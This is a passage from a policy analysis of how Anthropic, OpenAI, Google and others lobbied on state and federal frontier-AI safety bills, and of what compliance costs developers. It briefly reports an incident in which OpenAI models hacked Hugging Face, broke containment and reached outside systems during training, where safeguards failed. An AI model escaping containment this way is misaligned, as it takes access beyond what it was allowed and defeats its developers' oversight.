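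Cimino promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to prevent evaluator shopping, and would look at how the government might adjust the pace of the whole industry.

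Mowshowitz was not persuaded that a company would circulate a bill it did not want. He thought a dangerous model had to be taken down before the argument in court began, because some mistakes with frontier AI could not be undone. He also complained that the Hugging Face hack would not have met the draft's thresholds. That is a fair objection to the blocking power but a weaker one to the reporting rules, because Cimino said the draft, unlike SB 53, requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Mowshowitz did welcome the power to halt a model that a company uses only internally.

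Whether the draft would have headed off stricter law depends on what Congress would have passed without it. The draft is a gain over existing federal law, which has no such regime, but mostly a loss compared with the FRONTIER Act or what the next Congress might write. Its ceiling and lack of rulemaking would have made that loss hard to repair, as the theory predicts. Some of Anthropic's other conduct doesn't fit the theory well. The company opposed the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws more completely, and it has backed a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports.

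### Fear of the federal executive

Anthropic had another reason to want a weak federal regulator. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon. On 12 June, amid worries about the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's models, the administration used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Anthropic withdrew access for everyone to avoid breaking the order, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

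Bullock himself wrote that someone who took safety seriously but distrusted the president might well cut back rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, because those are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company they disliked. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model for up to 45 days before a court could review the decision, more than twice as long as the June suspension. Given its recent history, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge to decide first.

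Both bills would also stop other federal officials from suspending models on their own. The FRONTIER Act includes the president among those officials and makes its own procedure the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The protection therefore appeals to legislators of both parties, not only to Anthropic. It may not help the company much, though. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place, and the June order relied on them.

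Hashim agreed that the company wrote the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch", but he did not think this excused it. Fear of the president explains the judge, the lack of deference and perhaps the lack of rulemaking. It explains the evaluator clauses less well, because a pooled industry fund would have given a hostile administration little to abuse. It does not explain the ceiling, because a company worried about arbitrary federal power should want to keep the states as a counterweight, and the draft would have removed that counterweight.

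The ceiling may have been needed to win Republican votes, as Cimino implied. The FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic did not write, also had one. The bar on state courts suspending models still needs explaining, since the FRONTIER Act lacks one. It could reflect fear of politically motivated shutdowns by any government, or simply a wish to keep selling the models. Cimino's promise concerns a developer's ability to shut down a model, and does not clearly restore the courts' power to order a shutdown.

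### From a ceiling to a floor

The November elections changed the concessions needed to win votes. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the new majority takes over in January. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without him, since he has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

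On 19 November she published a summary that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, as in the July bill, a ceiling would prevent a state from requiring a report within 24 hours. A floor would allow that requirement, but the federal deadline would override California's 15-day one.

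Many rules are not as easy to rank as deadlines. If a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but let companies keep more of the findings secret, someone would have to decide which law was more protective. Broadband Breakfast lists this among the open questions, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Industry groups have less reason to want a federal law of this kind. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on 1 December that the real question was whether there would be a harmonised national approach. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have less reason to add rules, so a federal floor might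 produce nearly the uniformity Schruers wants, at a higher standard. Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which the White House opposed.

A floor would also remove most of what a company could gain by backing a weak federal law, because advocates could still go to the most receptive state. Their campaign would still cost little, so only a fairly strict federal law would deter them. A developer that mainly wants its competitors to carry the same duties can accept a floor, since whatever a state adds will bind them too, but a developer that mainly wants to avoid heavier duties has to oppose it. If Anthropic keeps asking for a ceiling now that Republican votes matter less, the October draft will be harder to explain as a compromise.

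## How companies responded when bills went beyond their existing practice

Anthropic's support for SB 53 cannot show which explanation is right, because all of them predict it. They differ on how a company would respond to a bill that would impose new burdens on it, to an exemption for small firms, and to a federal law that overrides state laws.

| | Common duty in the public interest | Raising rivals' costs | Heading off stricter law |
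|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Support | Support | Support |
| Costly new duties for every large developer | Support if they reduce risk and bind competitors | Support only if competitors would pay more | Oppose, or propose something milder |
| Exemption for small firms | Accept, except for small firms with powerful models | Oppose | No strong view |
| Federal law that bars stricter state laws | Accept only if the federal law is strong | Accept if competitors' costs stay high | Seek, even if the federal law is weak |

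A company that only wants to avoid expense would oppose every bill until one looked unavoidable, and then favour the mildest. Its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a company trying to prevent a stricter law, since both would end up supporting a weak one.

Since 2024, state legislatures have considered several bills that went further than SB 53 or in a different direction. The companies' public positions on these bills follow.

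| Bill | What it would have added or removed | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Added safety protocols before training, outside audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Asked for amendments, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Elon Musk in favour |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Added a ban on certain risky releases | Criticised it; supported the law once amended | Supported the law once amended | Trade groups opposed |
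| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Removed liability for some catastrophes | Opposed | Supported | |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Added a yearly outside audit | Supported | Supported | Chamber of Progress opposed |
| Senate proposal, Massachusetts, 2026 | Added outside evaluations every 120 days | Supported | Opposed, preferring the Illinois law | Google opposed |

### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

In July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislature that it would support SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it. It wanted them to narrow the Attorney General's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred, and to have courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding who was liable for a catastrophe. It also wanted them to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen the law. Anthropic argued that research on AI safety was too young for the state to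 prescribe particular precautions.

Senator Wiener accepted some of these requests in August. The amended bill replaced the division with a smaller board and restricted penalties for conduct that had not yet hurt anyone. It also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous, and he did not endorse it.

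The letters are mixed evidence. A company trying to defeat the bill would hardly have told the governor, a few weeks before his decision, that the bill would probably do more good than harm. But Anthropic had first helped to remove much of the state's power to act before a disaster, when a safety rule is most useful. The company's federal draft of October 2026 reflects the same preference for limiting the government's power to intervene early, since it would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before halting a model. Distrust of the Trump administration may have strengthened that preference, but Anthropic already held it in 2024.

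OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate AI's national-security risks. Google registered as opposed unless amended, and Meta registered "concerns". MIT Technology Review counts all three among the companies that came out against the bill. Musk, whose xAI competes with them, said California should probably pass it. By 2026 xAI was suing to stop Colorado's AI law, so a chief executive's support for one law is weak evidence of how his company will respond when a different law applies to it.

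MIT Technology Review reported that Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act with SB 1047's defeat in mind and hoped his draft would answer many of the objections to the earlier bill. Industry groups still opposed the RAISE Act, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Tech:NYC, which both have Google and Meta as members, and the AI Alliance, to which Meta belongs.

Anthropic took no official position when New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised some of the bill's definitions as too broad. He also warned that multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations were a risk to smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, replied that he had designed it not to apply to small companies, and it did cover only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power.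 Opponents of SB 53 made a similarly weak argument about startups a few months later.

After Governor Hochul brought New York's law into line with California's, both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Anthropic had likewise endorsed SB 53 three days after amendments removed the audits. In 2025, then, Anthropic supported a bill only once it required roughly what the company already did. All of the explanations are consistent with this, but the explanation that companies want to head off stricter laws predicts it most clearly.

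Two other California bills from 2025 are less useful as tests. SB 813, in its original form, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A developer might support such a bill for the outside checks or for the legal protection. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. Most of its costs would have fallen on auditors, so a developer could support it without taking on much burden.

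### An audit and a liability shield in Illinois

Illinois considered two bills in 2026 that divided the companies differently. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the protection covered cases in which AI helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI backed the bill. Anthropic opposed it, saying that transparency laws should also hold developers accountable.

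The shield would have cost Anthropic nothing and might have saved it a lot of money. It would also have protected OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic would not have lost ground to them. A company trying to avoid heavy regulation should have wanted it. Anthropic's opposition is therefore better evidence of a public-interest motive than its endorsement of SB 53, although the company might also have cared about its reputation or thought the bill would fail anyway.

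The shield also conflicts with the economic case for a common duty. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm delays releasing an untested system partly because it would have to pay for some of any damage the system caused. If a law removes that liability, only the prospect of losing customers or its own investment gives the firm a reason to wait. OpenAI could have believed that uncertainty over lawsuits would hold back useful products, but it was asking to carry less of the risk rather than to share a duty with its competitors.

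Both companies supported SB 315, the audit law, when the legislature passed it in May 2026. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's state and local government relations, said its requirements mirrored safety testing that leading firms already did voluntarily, according to a news report that SoylentNews reposted. He valued the law as a baseline for every leading developer, the same argument Anthropic had made for SB 53. By his account, the law would add little to Anthropic's costs. The audit still went beyond existing practice, because a company that tests its own models does not normally pay an outsider to check whether it kept its promises and then publish the findings.

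The same report suggested that large AI firms might benefit from requirements that they could meet easily and smaller firms could not. The suggestion is wrong about the audit, which only large frontier developers have to commission.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, objected that the Illinois law would make companies expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime with "all liability and no standards". Google and Apple are members of his group, though that does not show what Google itself thinks. His doubt about the auditors was fair, because few firms have audited a frontier developer. But auditors under the law mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, which requires less scientific agreement than judging whether a model is safe.

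OpenAI's support came before its models hacked Hugging Face in July, so the incident cannot explain why the company accepted a binding audit that the Business Software Alliance, to which OpenAI belongs, had called premature in 2025. Chris Lehane said OpenAI was pressing other states to pass similar laws. If most states copied Illinois, the company would face one set of duties, and a state that wanted to require more would have to justify departing from the common text.

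### Evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate tested that strategy almost immediately. On 24 July 2026 it passed a $575.4 million economic development package that included AI rules, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

An amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would make a large frontier developer publish a risk report on the models it has released and on any internal model that is materially more capable. The report would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The developer would update it at least every 180 days and compare each type of risk with the level in the previous report. An outside auditor would also check each year that the developer had complied with the other disclosure duties, much as in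 Illinois.

The proposal's outside evaluations set it apart. At least once every 120 days, an outside evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models. The evaluator would have access to the most capable models and to unredacted documents, and could question the developer. It would also assess how far the models could automate AI research, and state whether it disagreed with anything in the developer's risk report. The evaluator would publish its findings itself, with limited redactions.

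A developer must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report. If it updated the report only every 180 days, it would need an evaluation after each update and another in between, or about four a year. If it updated every 120 days, three would be enough. Illinois law requires one outside review a year.

Fernandez called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to follow Illinois instead, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

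Fowler's comparison describes the difference well but does not show that the lighter check is enough. An inspection can confirm that brake lights work because everyone agrees on what a working brake light is. There is no such agreement on what makes a frontier model safe, and an auditor who confirms that a company followed a lax framework has learned little about how dangerous its models are.

OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. The Senate's evaluation clause does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Evaluators would still take up the time of staff who understand the models, and a critical report might persuade a company to postpone a release. But the delay would be much smaller than under a rule that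 required approval before release.

The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google also opposed the bill. According to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), Google objected that no standards exist for the tests, so nobody could be sure what the results meant or whether a company had complied.

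The amendment's timetable lends some support to Google's position. The duty to hold evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but the Attorney General would have a year after the act took effect to finish a plan that includes standards for evaluators. Evaluators could therefore start work before the state had set those standards. Delaying the duty until the standards were ready would fix this without changing the rest of the proposal.

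### What Anthropic's support in Massachusetts is worth

The proposal would newly require Anthropic to admit outside evaluators several times a year, and the company could not prevent them from publishing an unfavourable opinion. If Anthropic's aim were to head off stricter law, we would expect it to oppose the proposal, and it could easily have joined OpenAI in asking for the Illinois text.

However, Anthropic was already doing part of what was proposed. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has committed it to publishing risk reports every three to six months. Rivals without a comparable routine would have more to change. This resembles the case in Salop and Scheffman's theory where a standard describes what one firm already does. It is still hard to see how Anthropic would profit, because evaluations are a fixed cost, and three a year would not drive Google or OpenAI out of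 the market.

The bill was also far from certain to become law when Anthropic praised it, so the praise carried less risk than it would have for a bill about to pass. Governor Maura Healey had not included the AI rules in her own economic proposal, and the House still had to agree to them. In mid-November the package was still with a conference committee, which had until 5 January 2027 to reach a compromise, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026).

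These doubts change the earlier example about sincerity, in which endorsing a burdensome rule made the odds of sincerity ten to one because an insincere company would do so only 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that such a company would back the Massachusetts proposal 25 per cent of the time, since it already writes risk reports and expects the bill may fail. The odds of sincerity then fall to two to one. The figures are invented, but a reduction of that size seems about right for a public statement that has not yet burdened the company.

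Anthropic's federal draft is a more serious difficulty. Less than three months after calling the Massachusetts proposal the strongest in the country, Anthropic circulated a bill that would probably have displaced most of it. The draft would override state laws on the subjects the proposal covers, as Baker Botts' law firm note *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

The Massachusetts text also contains most of the protections against evaluator shopping that Anthropic suggested in June and then left out of the federal draft. The Attorney General would set standards for evaluators and explore licensing and pooled funding, and could rate evaluators on their rigour and track record. Anthropic's willingness to accept these protections in Massachusetts suggests that it could have tolerated them in the federal draft too. It may have left them out because it thought a Republican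 Congress would not pass them. In that case, the company would be trading a strong state rule for a weak national one, and it has not publicly explained why that would be good for safety.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, although it had supported the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

OpenAI had already moved from opposing state frontier laws to promoting a version of them before the hack, and it accepted the Illinois audit in May. In August, after the hack, it asked California to require monitoring during training, which is when its own safeguards had failed. That request went beyond anything it had accepted earlier, so the hack probably changed what the company thought developers should have to do.

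OpenAI's preference for one national rule is much older. Kwon argued in 2024 that AI should be regulated federally rather than through SB 1047, and Lehane argued for federal regulation again in 2025. OpenAI's letters of 18 and 19 August 2026 to Senator Barry Finegold and the Massachusetts conference committee proposed copying Illinois. Shopifreaks reports that OpenAI then said it wanted independent assessments handled federally. The September call came three weeks after those letters, and a national law could have spared the company the evaluations in Massachusetts.

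Congress was discussing a law that might go beyond companies' existing practice. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks on a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and could send in government auditors. The measure would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, so a company could call for them in September without expecting to be bound by them soon.

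OpenAI's lobbyists backed regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner reporting cited in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. This does not look like a simple attempt to avoid regulation. The bill would require a company of OpenAI's size to have licensed evaluators judge whether its framework is adequate, which is a harder test than the Illinois audit. But the July bill also limited how far state law could go, and support for some provisions need not mean support for all.

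On balance, circumstances explain the timing of the September call, and a real but limited change of view explains its content. OpenAI now accepts compulsory outside checks, which it did not in 2025, but it has not accepted that a state may require more than the national standard. Representative Trahan's revised bill would leave stricter state laws in force, so if OpenAI supports it, the company will have changed its view on that point too.

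### Election and lobbying money

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The money is easier to trace to individuals than to companies.

Leading the Future is a network of such committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports candidates who favour a light national framework for AI. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. These totals include money that did not go to Leading the Future.

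On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter AI safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Amodei also funded Public First.

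In 2025 Meta formed its own political committees, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. It promised tens of millions of dollars to each. Meta focused on the states because their legislatures write most of the rules that would bind it while Congress delays.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The $23 million total is close to the $21.3 million that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports, citing The Intercept's analysis of federal records. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

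Anthropic criticised Bores's bill in 2025, and in October 2026 Bores criticised Anthropic's federal draft as too weak. Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener wrote SB 1047, which Anthropic had worked to narrow. A company that wanted Congress to pass only mild rules would have found safer allies than Bores and Wiener, although Anthropic does not choose the candidates Public First supports.

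Leading the Future's spending against Bores is easier to interpret. He was a state legislator whose bill had already become law in an amended form, so defeating him could not undo it. His defeat could keep him from writing a stricter federal law and warn other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, described the network's aim as intimidation in remarks reproduced in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Deterring future bills serves the same interest as backing a weak one, though the goals differ.

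The election results are weak evidence of whose spending affected the outcomes. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed and 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, and only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general election races, by The Intercept's count. A donor who backs likely winners will have a high success rate and may get a hearing from them afterwards, but changes few outcomes.

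The amount of spending also doesn't reveal a motive. If a company spends $20 million because it expects this to raise the chance of a law by 2 percentage points, and it is calculating correctly, the law must be worth at least $1 billion to it. That value could come from fewer catastrophes, a weaker competitor, or avoiding something harsher. Spending does show that a company or its executives care more about the outcome than a press release would suggest, and the candidates they support give some idea of which outcome they want.

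Personal donations are even weaker evidence of a company's position. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but his donations do not commit the company to anything, and Leading the Future, the network he had funded, opposed a legislator whose law OpenAI had come to praise. In September 2026, the month OpenAI called for national rules, Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation to the network, according to New York Times reporting relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. He may have changed his mind, or judged that the network had become unpopular.

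### Which predictions hold

Anthropic's response to costly new duties has changed over time. In 2024 and 2025 it sought weaker enforcement and gave its support after bills were amended, as would be expected if it were trying to head off stricter law. In 2026 it opposed a liability shield that would have benefited it and supported evaluations that would have burdened it, as would be expected if it were acting in the public interest. Anthropic says it has always regarded transparency as a first step, which would explain the change. Its growth would also explain it, since a larger company can afford duties that it once resisted.

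OpenAI and Google fit the other pattern more closely. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, accepted SB 53 after it passed, and then promoted the Illinois law as the most that other states should require. At each stage it accepted roughly what had become unavoidable and opposed the next step. The main exception is the training rules it requested in California, which came after an embarrassing failure at the company.

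The theory that AI developers support disclosure laws to raise rivals' costs does not easily explain why Anthropic proposed exempting small firms from SB 53. Anthropic also objected that the RAISE Act would hurt small companies, though this was a poor argument. The best evidence for the theory is the budget test in Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which would raise costs for a few well-funded competitors with little revenue. But the test would also close a gap in SB 53, and a company with such a budget can pay for an audit, so the proposal is consistent with a public-interest motive too.

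The companies differed most clearly on preemption. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported the 2025 moratorium without a strong federal law to replace the state laws it would have blocked, as would be expected if they wanted to head off stricter law. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, but its October 2026 draft included a ceiling on state law and did not meet the company's own condition for accepting one, so its record is inconsistent.

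### What private lobbying could hide

Public positions may also differ from what companies ask for in private. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against parts of the law that would have applied to their general-purpose models, but mostly avoided opposing it in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for regulation at the time. Reporters did not find similar lobbying by Anthropic.

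American filings would not necessarily reveal such a gap, because federal lobbying reports list how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The increase could have paid for meetings to strengthen the FRONTIER Act, to weaken it, or to promote Anthropic's own draft. The company also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to support data-centre development, an ordinary commercial interest that it rarely mentions when arguing publicly for safety rules.

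Election filings also have gaps. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. If so, voters who saw the advertisements could not readily learn who had made or placed them.

Anthropic's October draft was circulating in Congress before Politico published it, which shows how a company's private position can become public. A bill's sponsor can usually see which amendments each company requested. Publishing those requests, which companies are free to do themselves, would provide the clearest evidence of their motives.

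## Who pays to comply, and whether smaller firms are shut out

Anthropic could use disclosure laws to raise its rivals' costs only if SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois cost some competitor much more than they cost Anthropic. That depends on which developers the laws cover and how much compliance costs.

### Which developers the laws cover

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can only estimate who has passed the computing threshold. CSIS relied on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. CSIS concluded that in practice SB 53 covers only OpenAI and xAI. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft with a $100 million revenue threshold, named the same two companies.

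Epoch's list of three models is almost certainly too short. All three appear on Shen and Lim's chart of models from 2020 to 2025 in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, so Epoch had counted nothing from 2026. The list omits Anthropic's Mythos, which came out in April and which CSIS describes as reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch probably lacked the information to estimate newer models. Anthropic told California's legislature that SB 53 would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and Briefly's *Newsom signs bill specifically targeting a handful of Bay Area tech giants* counts Google and Meta among the companies with the heavier duties.

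| Position under SB 53 | Developers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties, by published estimates | OpenAI, xAI | Epoch AI's figures, in CSIS |
| Heavier duties, probably | Anthropic, Google, Meta | Anthropic's letter to the legislature; Briefly |
| Heavier duties as soon as they train a frontier model | Microsoft, Alibaba and other large companies | Their revenue; no published estimate puts a model of theirs over the threshold |
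| Lighter duties | Well-funded laboratories with a frontier model and little revenue | No confirmed example |
| No duties | DeepSeek, on present estimates; startups that build on other companies' models | Computing power below the threshold |

Nearly all AI startups belong in the last row. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers under New York's law if they only use, license, host or build applications on others' models. Retraining someone else's open model does not bring a startup under California's law either, unless the startup itself uses more than 10^26 operations. JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises companies to add up the computing power behind every foundation model they have trained or modified, and for most companies that calculation is the only work the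 law creates.

A startup with a rich backer has more reason to worry, because the revenue threshold includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates may include major investors. An ordinary venture investment probably would not make the investor an affiliate, since affiliation normally means control.

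### What compliance costs

The California legislature estimated SB 53's cost to the state but not to developers. In August 2025, when the bill still required audits, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. The committee thought the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year under the final text. These figures are a poor guide to a developer's costs, but they give a rough price for the staff involved, up to $250,000 a year per post.

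To estimate what New York's RAISE Act would cost developers, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $300 an hour, a rate chosen here for illustration, that is $321,000 to $843,000 in the first year and $84,000 to $480,000 in each later year.

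The method is weak because a chatbot reading a bill has no record of what any company spent to comply. Rinehart himself took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the costs were. He also used the June 2025 text, which required outside audits and barred unreasonably risky releases, so the estimate includes duties that New York later dropped. But it counts only hours of work, so it leaves out auditors' fees.

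AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* had used the same method on a federal proposal requiring AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. The official estimate for the first year was 333 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. AEI concluded that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs, but for this rule's first year two of the three chatbots came close to the official figure, and the highest estimate was about four times the lowest.

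Larger figures come from Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeat others' estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. The 17 per cent figure comes from a study published in 2021, three years before the Act became law. These estimates apply to AI systems generally, for which compliance can mean redesigning the product. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 17 per cent would be $170 million, far more than anyone could plausibly spend writing a safety framework.

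The cost of complying with SB 53 depends mostly on what a developer already does. A company that tests its models and publishes the results needs lawyers to check its documents and someone to meet the deadlines. Alex Bores similarly said that the RAISE Act would not require many changes from most AI companies. A company that has never tested for catastrophic risk could legally say so in its published framework, but few would want to, so it may feel pressure to buy tests that the law does not require. Those tests could cost far more than the paperwork, but they would also provide most of the safety benefit.

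### A fixed cost at different sizes

Suppose complying with the heavier duties costs $5 million a year, well above what Rinehart's hours imply, and complying with the lighter duties costs $100,000. The largest revenue in the table, $47 billion, is the annual rate Anthropic said it had reached in May 2026.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100,000 | 0.2% |
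| $499 million | $100,000 | 0.02% |
| $501 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $5 million | 0.1% |
| $47 billion | $5 million | 0.01% |

As a share of revenue, the burden is heaviest just above the revenue threshold, where it is more than 90 times Anthropic's. Critics are therefore right that the heavier duties favour the biggest companies. But a cost of 1 per cent of revenue, though irritating, would rarely decide whether a company that had trained a frontier model survived. If its revenue doubled each year, the cost would fall to a quarter of 1 per cent of revenue within two years.

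There may be no company in that position today. OpenAI and xAI both expect revenue in the billions, according to CSIS, and Google, Meta and Anthropic earn far more than $500 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in over $400 billion a year, so as a share of revenue, the same $5 million would cost it about an eighth of what it would cost Anthropic.

Some compliance costs rise with the number of frontier models a developer releases, because it must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified one. Established developers release models most often, which slightly reduces their advantage. Penalties increase that advantage. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 unless amended asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before a fine, which would most help companies just over the threshold, whose legal teams are likely to be small.

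### How smaller firms could still be hurt

The laws' thresholds spare smaller developers most of the burden, but those thresholds could change. The National Law Review expects the Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions to change the scope of California's law, though the legislature would have to agree. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York lets its regulators write rules directly, so compliance there could become more demanding without a legislative vote.

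The computing threshold will also cover more companies if it stays unchanged. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch AI research estimating that the computing used in frontier training grows four to five times a year. A developer that kept up that pace would go from 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about a year and a half. CSIS found about fifteen models in that range, but an update that the 2025 paper also cites had already counted 30 at or above 10^25, so published counts differ. Developers that cross the threshold with little revenue would have only the lighter duties. The EU is stricter with them, since it applies its heaviest duties from 10^25 operations and its AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

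Dropping the revenue test would hurt smaller firms more than lowering the computing threshold would. New York nearly adopted a law without a revenue test. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million in computing costs on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A startup could have met that test by spending its investors' money before it had any customers. The original act also set higher fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law reduced these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California law.

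Michigan's HB 4668 still uses a spending test, of $5 million on one model and $100 million on all models within 12 months, and it would require outside audits. A laboratory that met this test but had no revenue would have to pay for an audit with its investors' money. This would hurt a new frontier developer more than any other measure in the state bills, but CSIS reports that the bill is not close to passing. Illinois requires audits only for large frontier developers, but those just above the revenue threshold may still find an audit expensive if there are few qualified auditors and the largest developers book them first.

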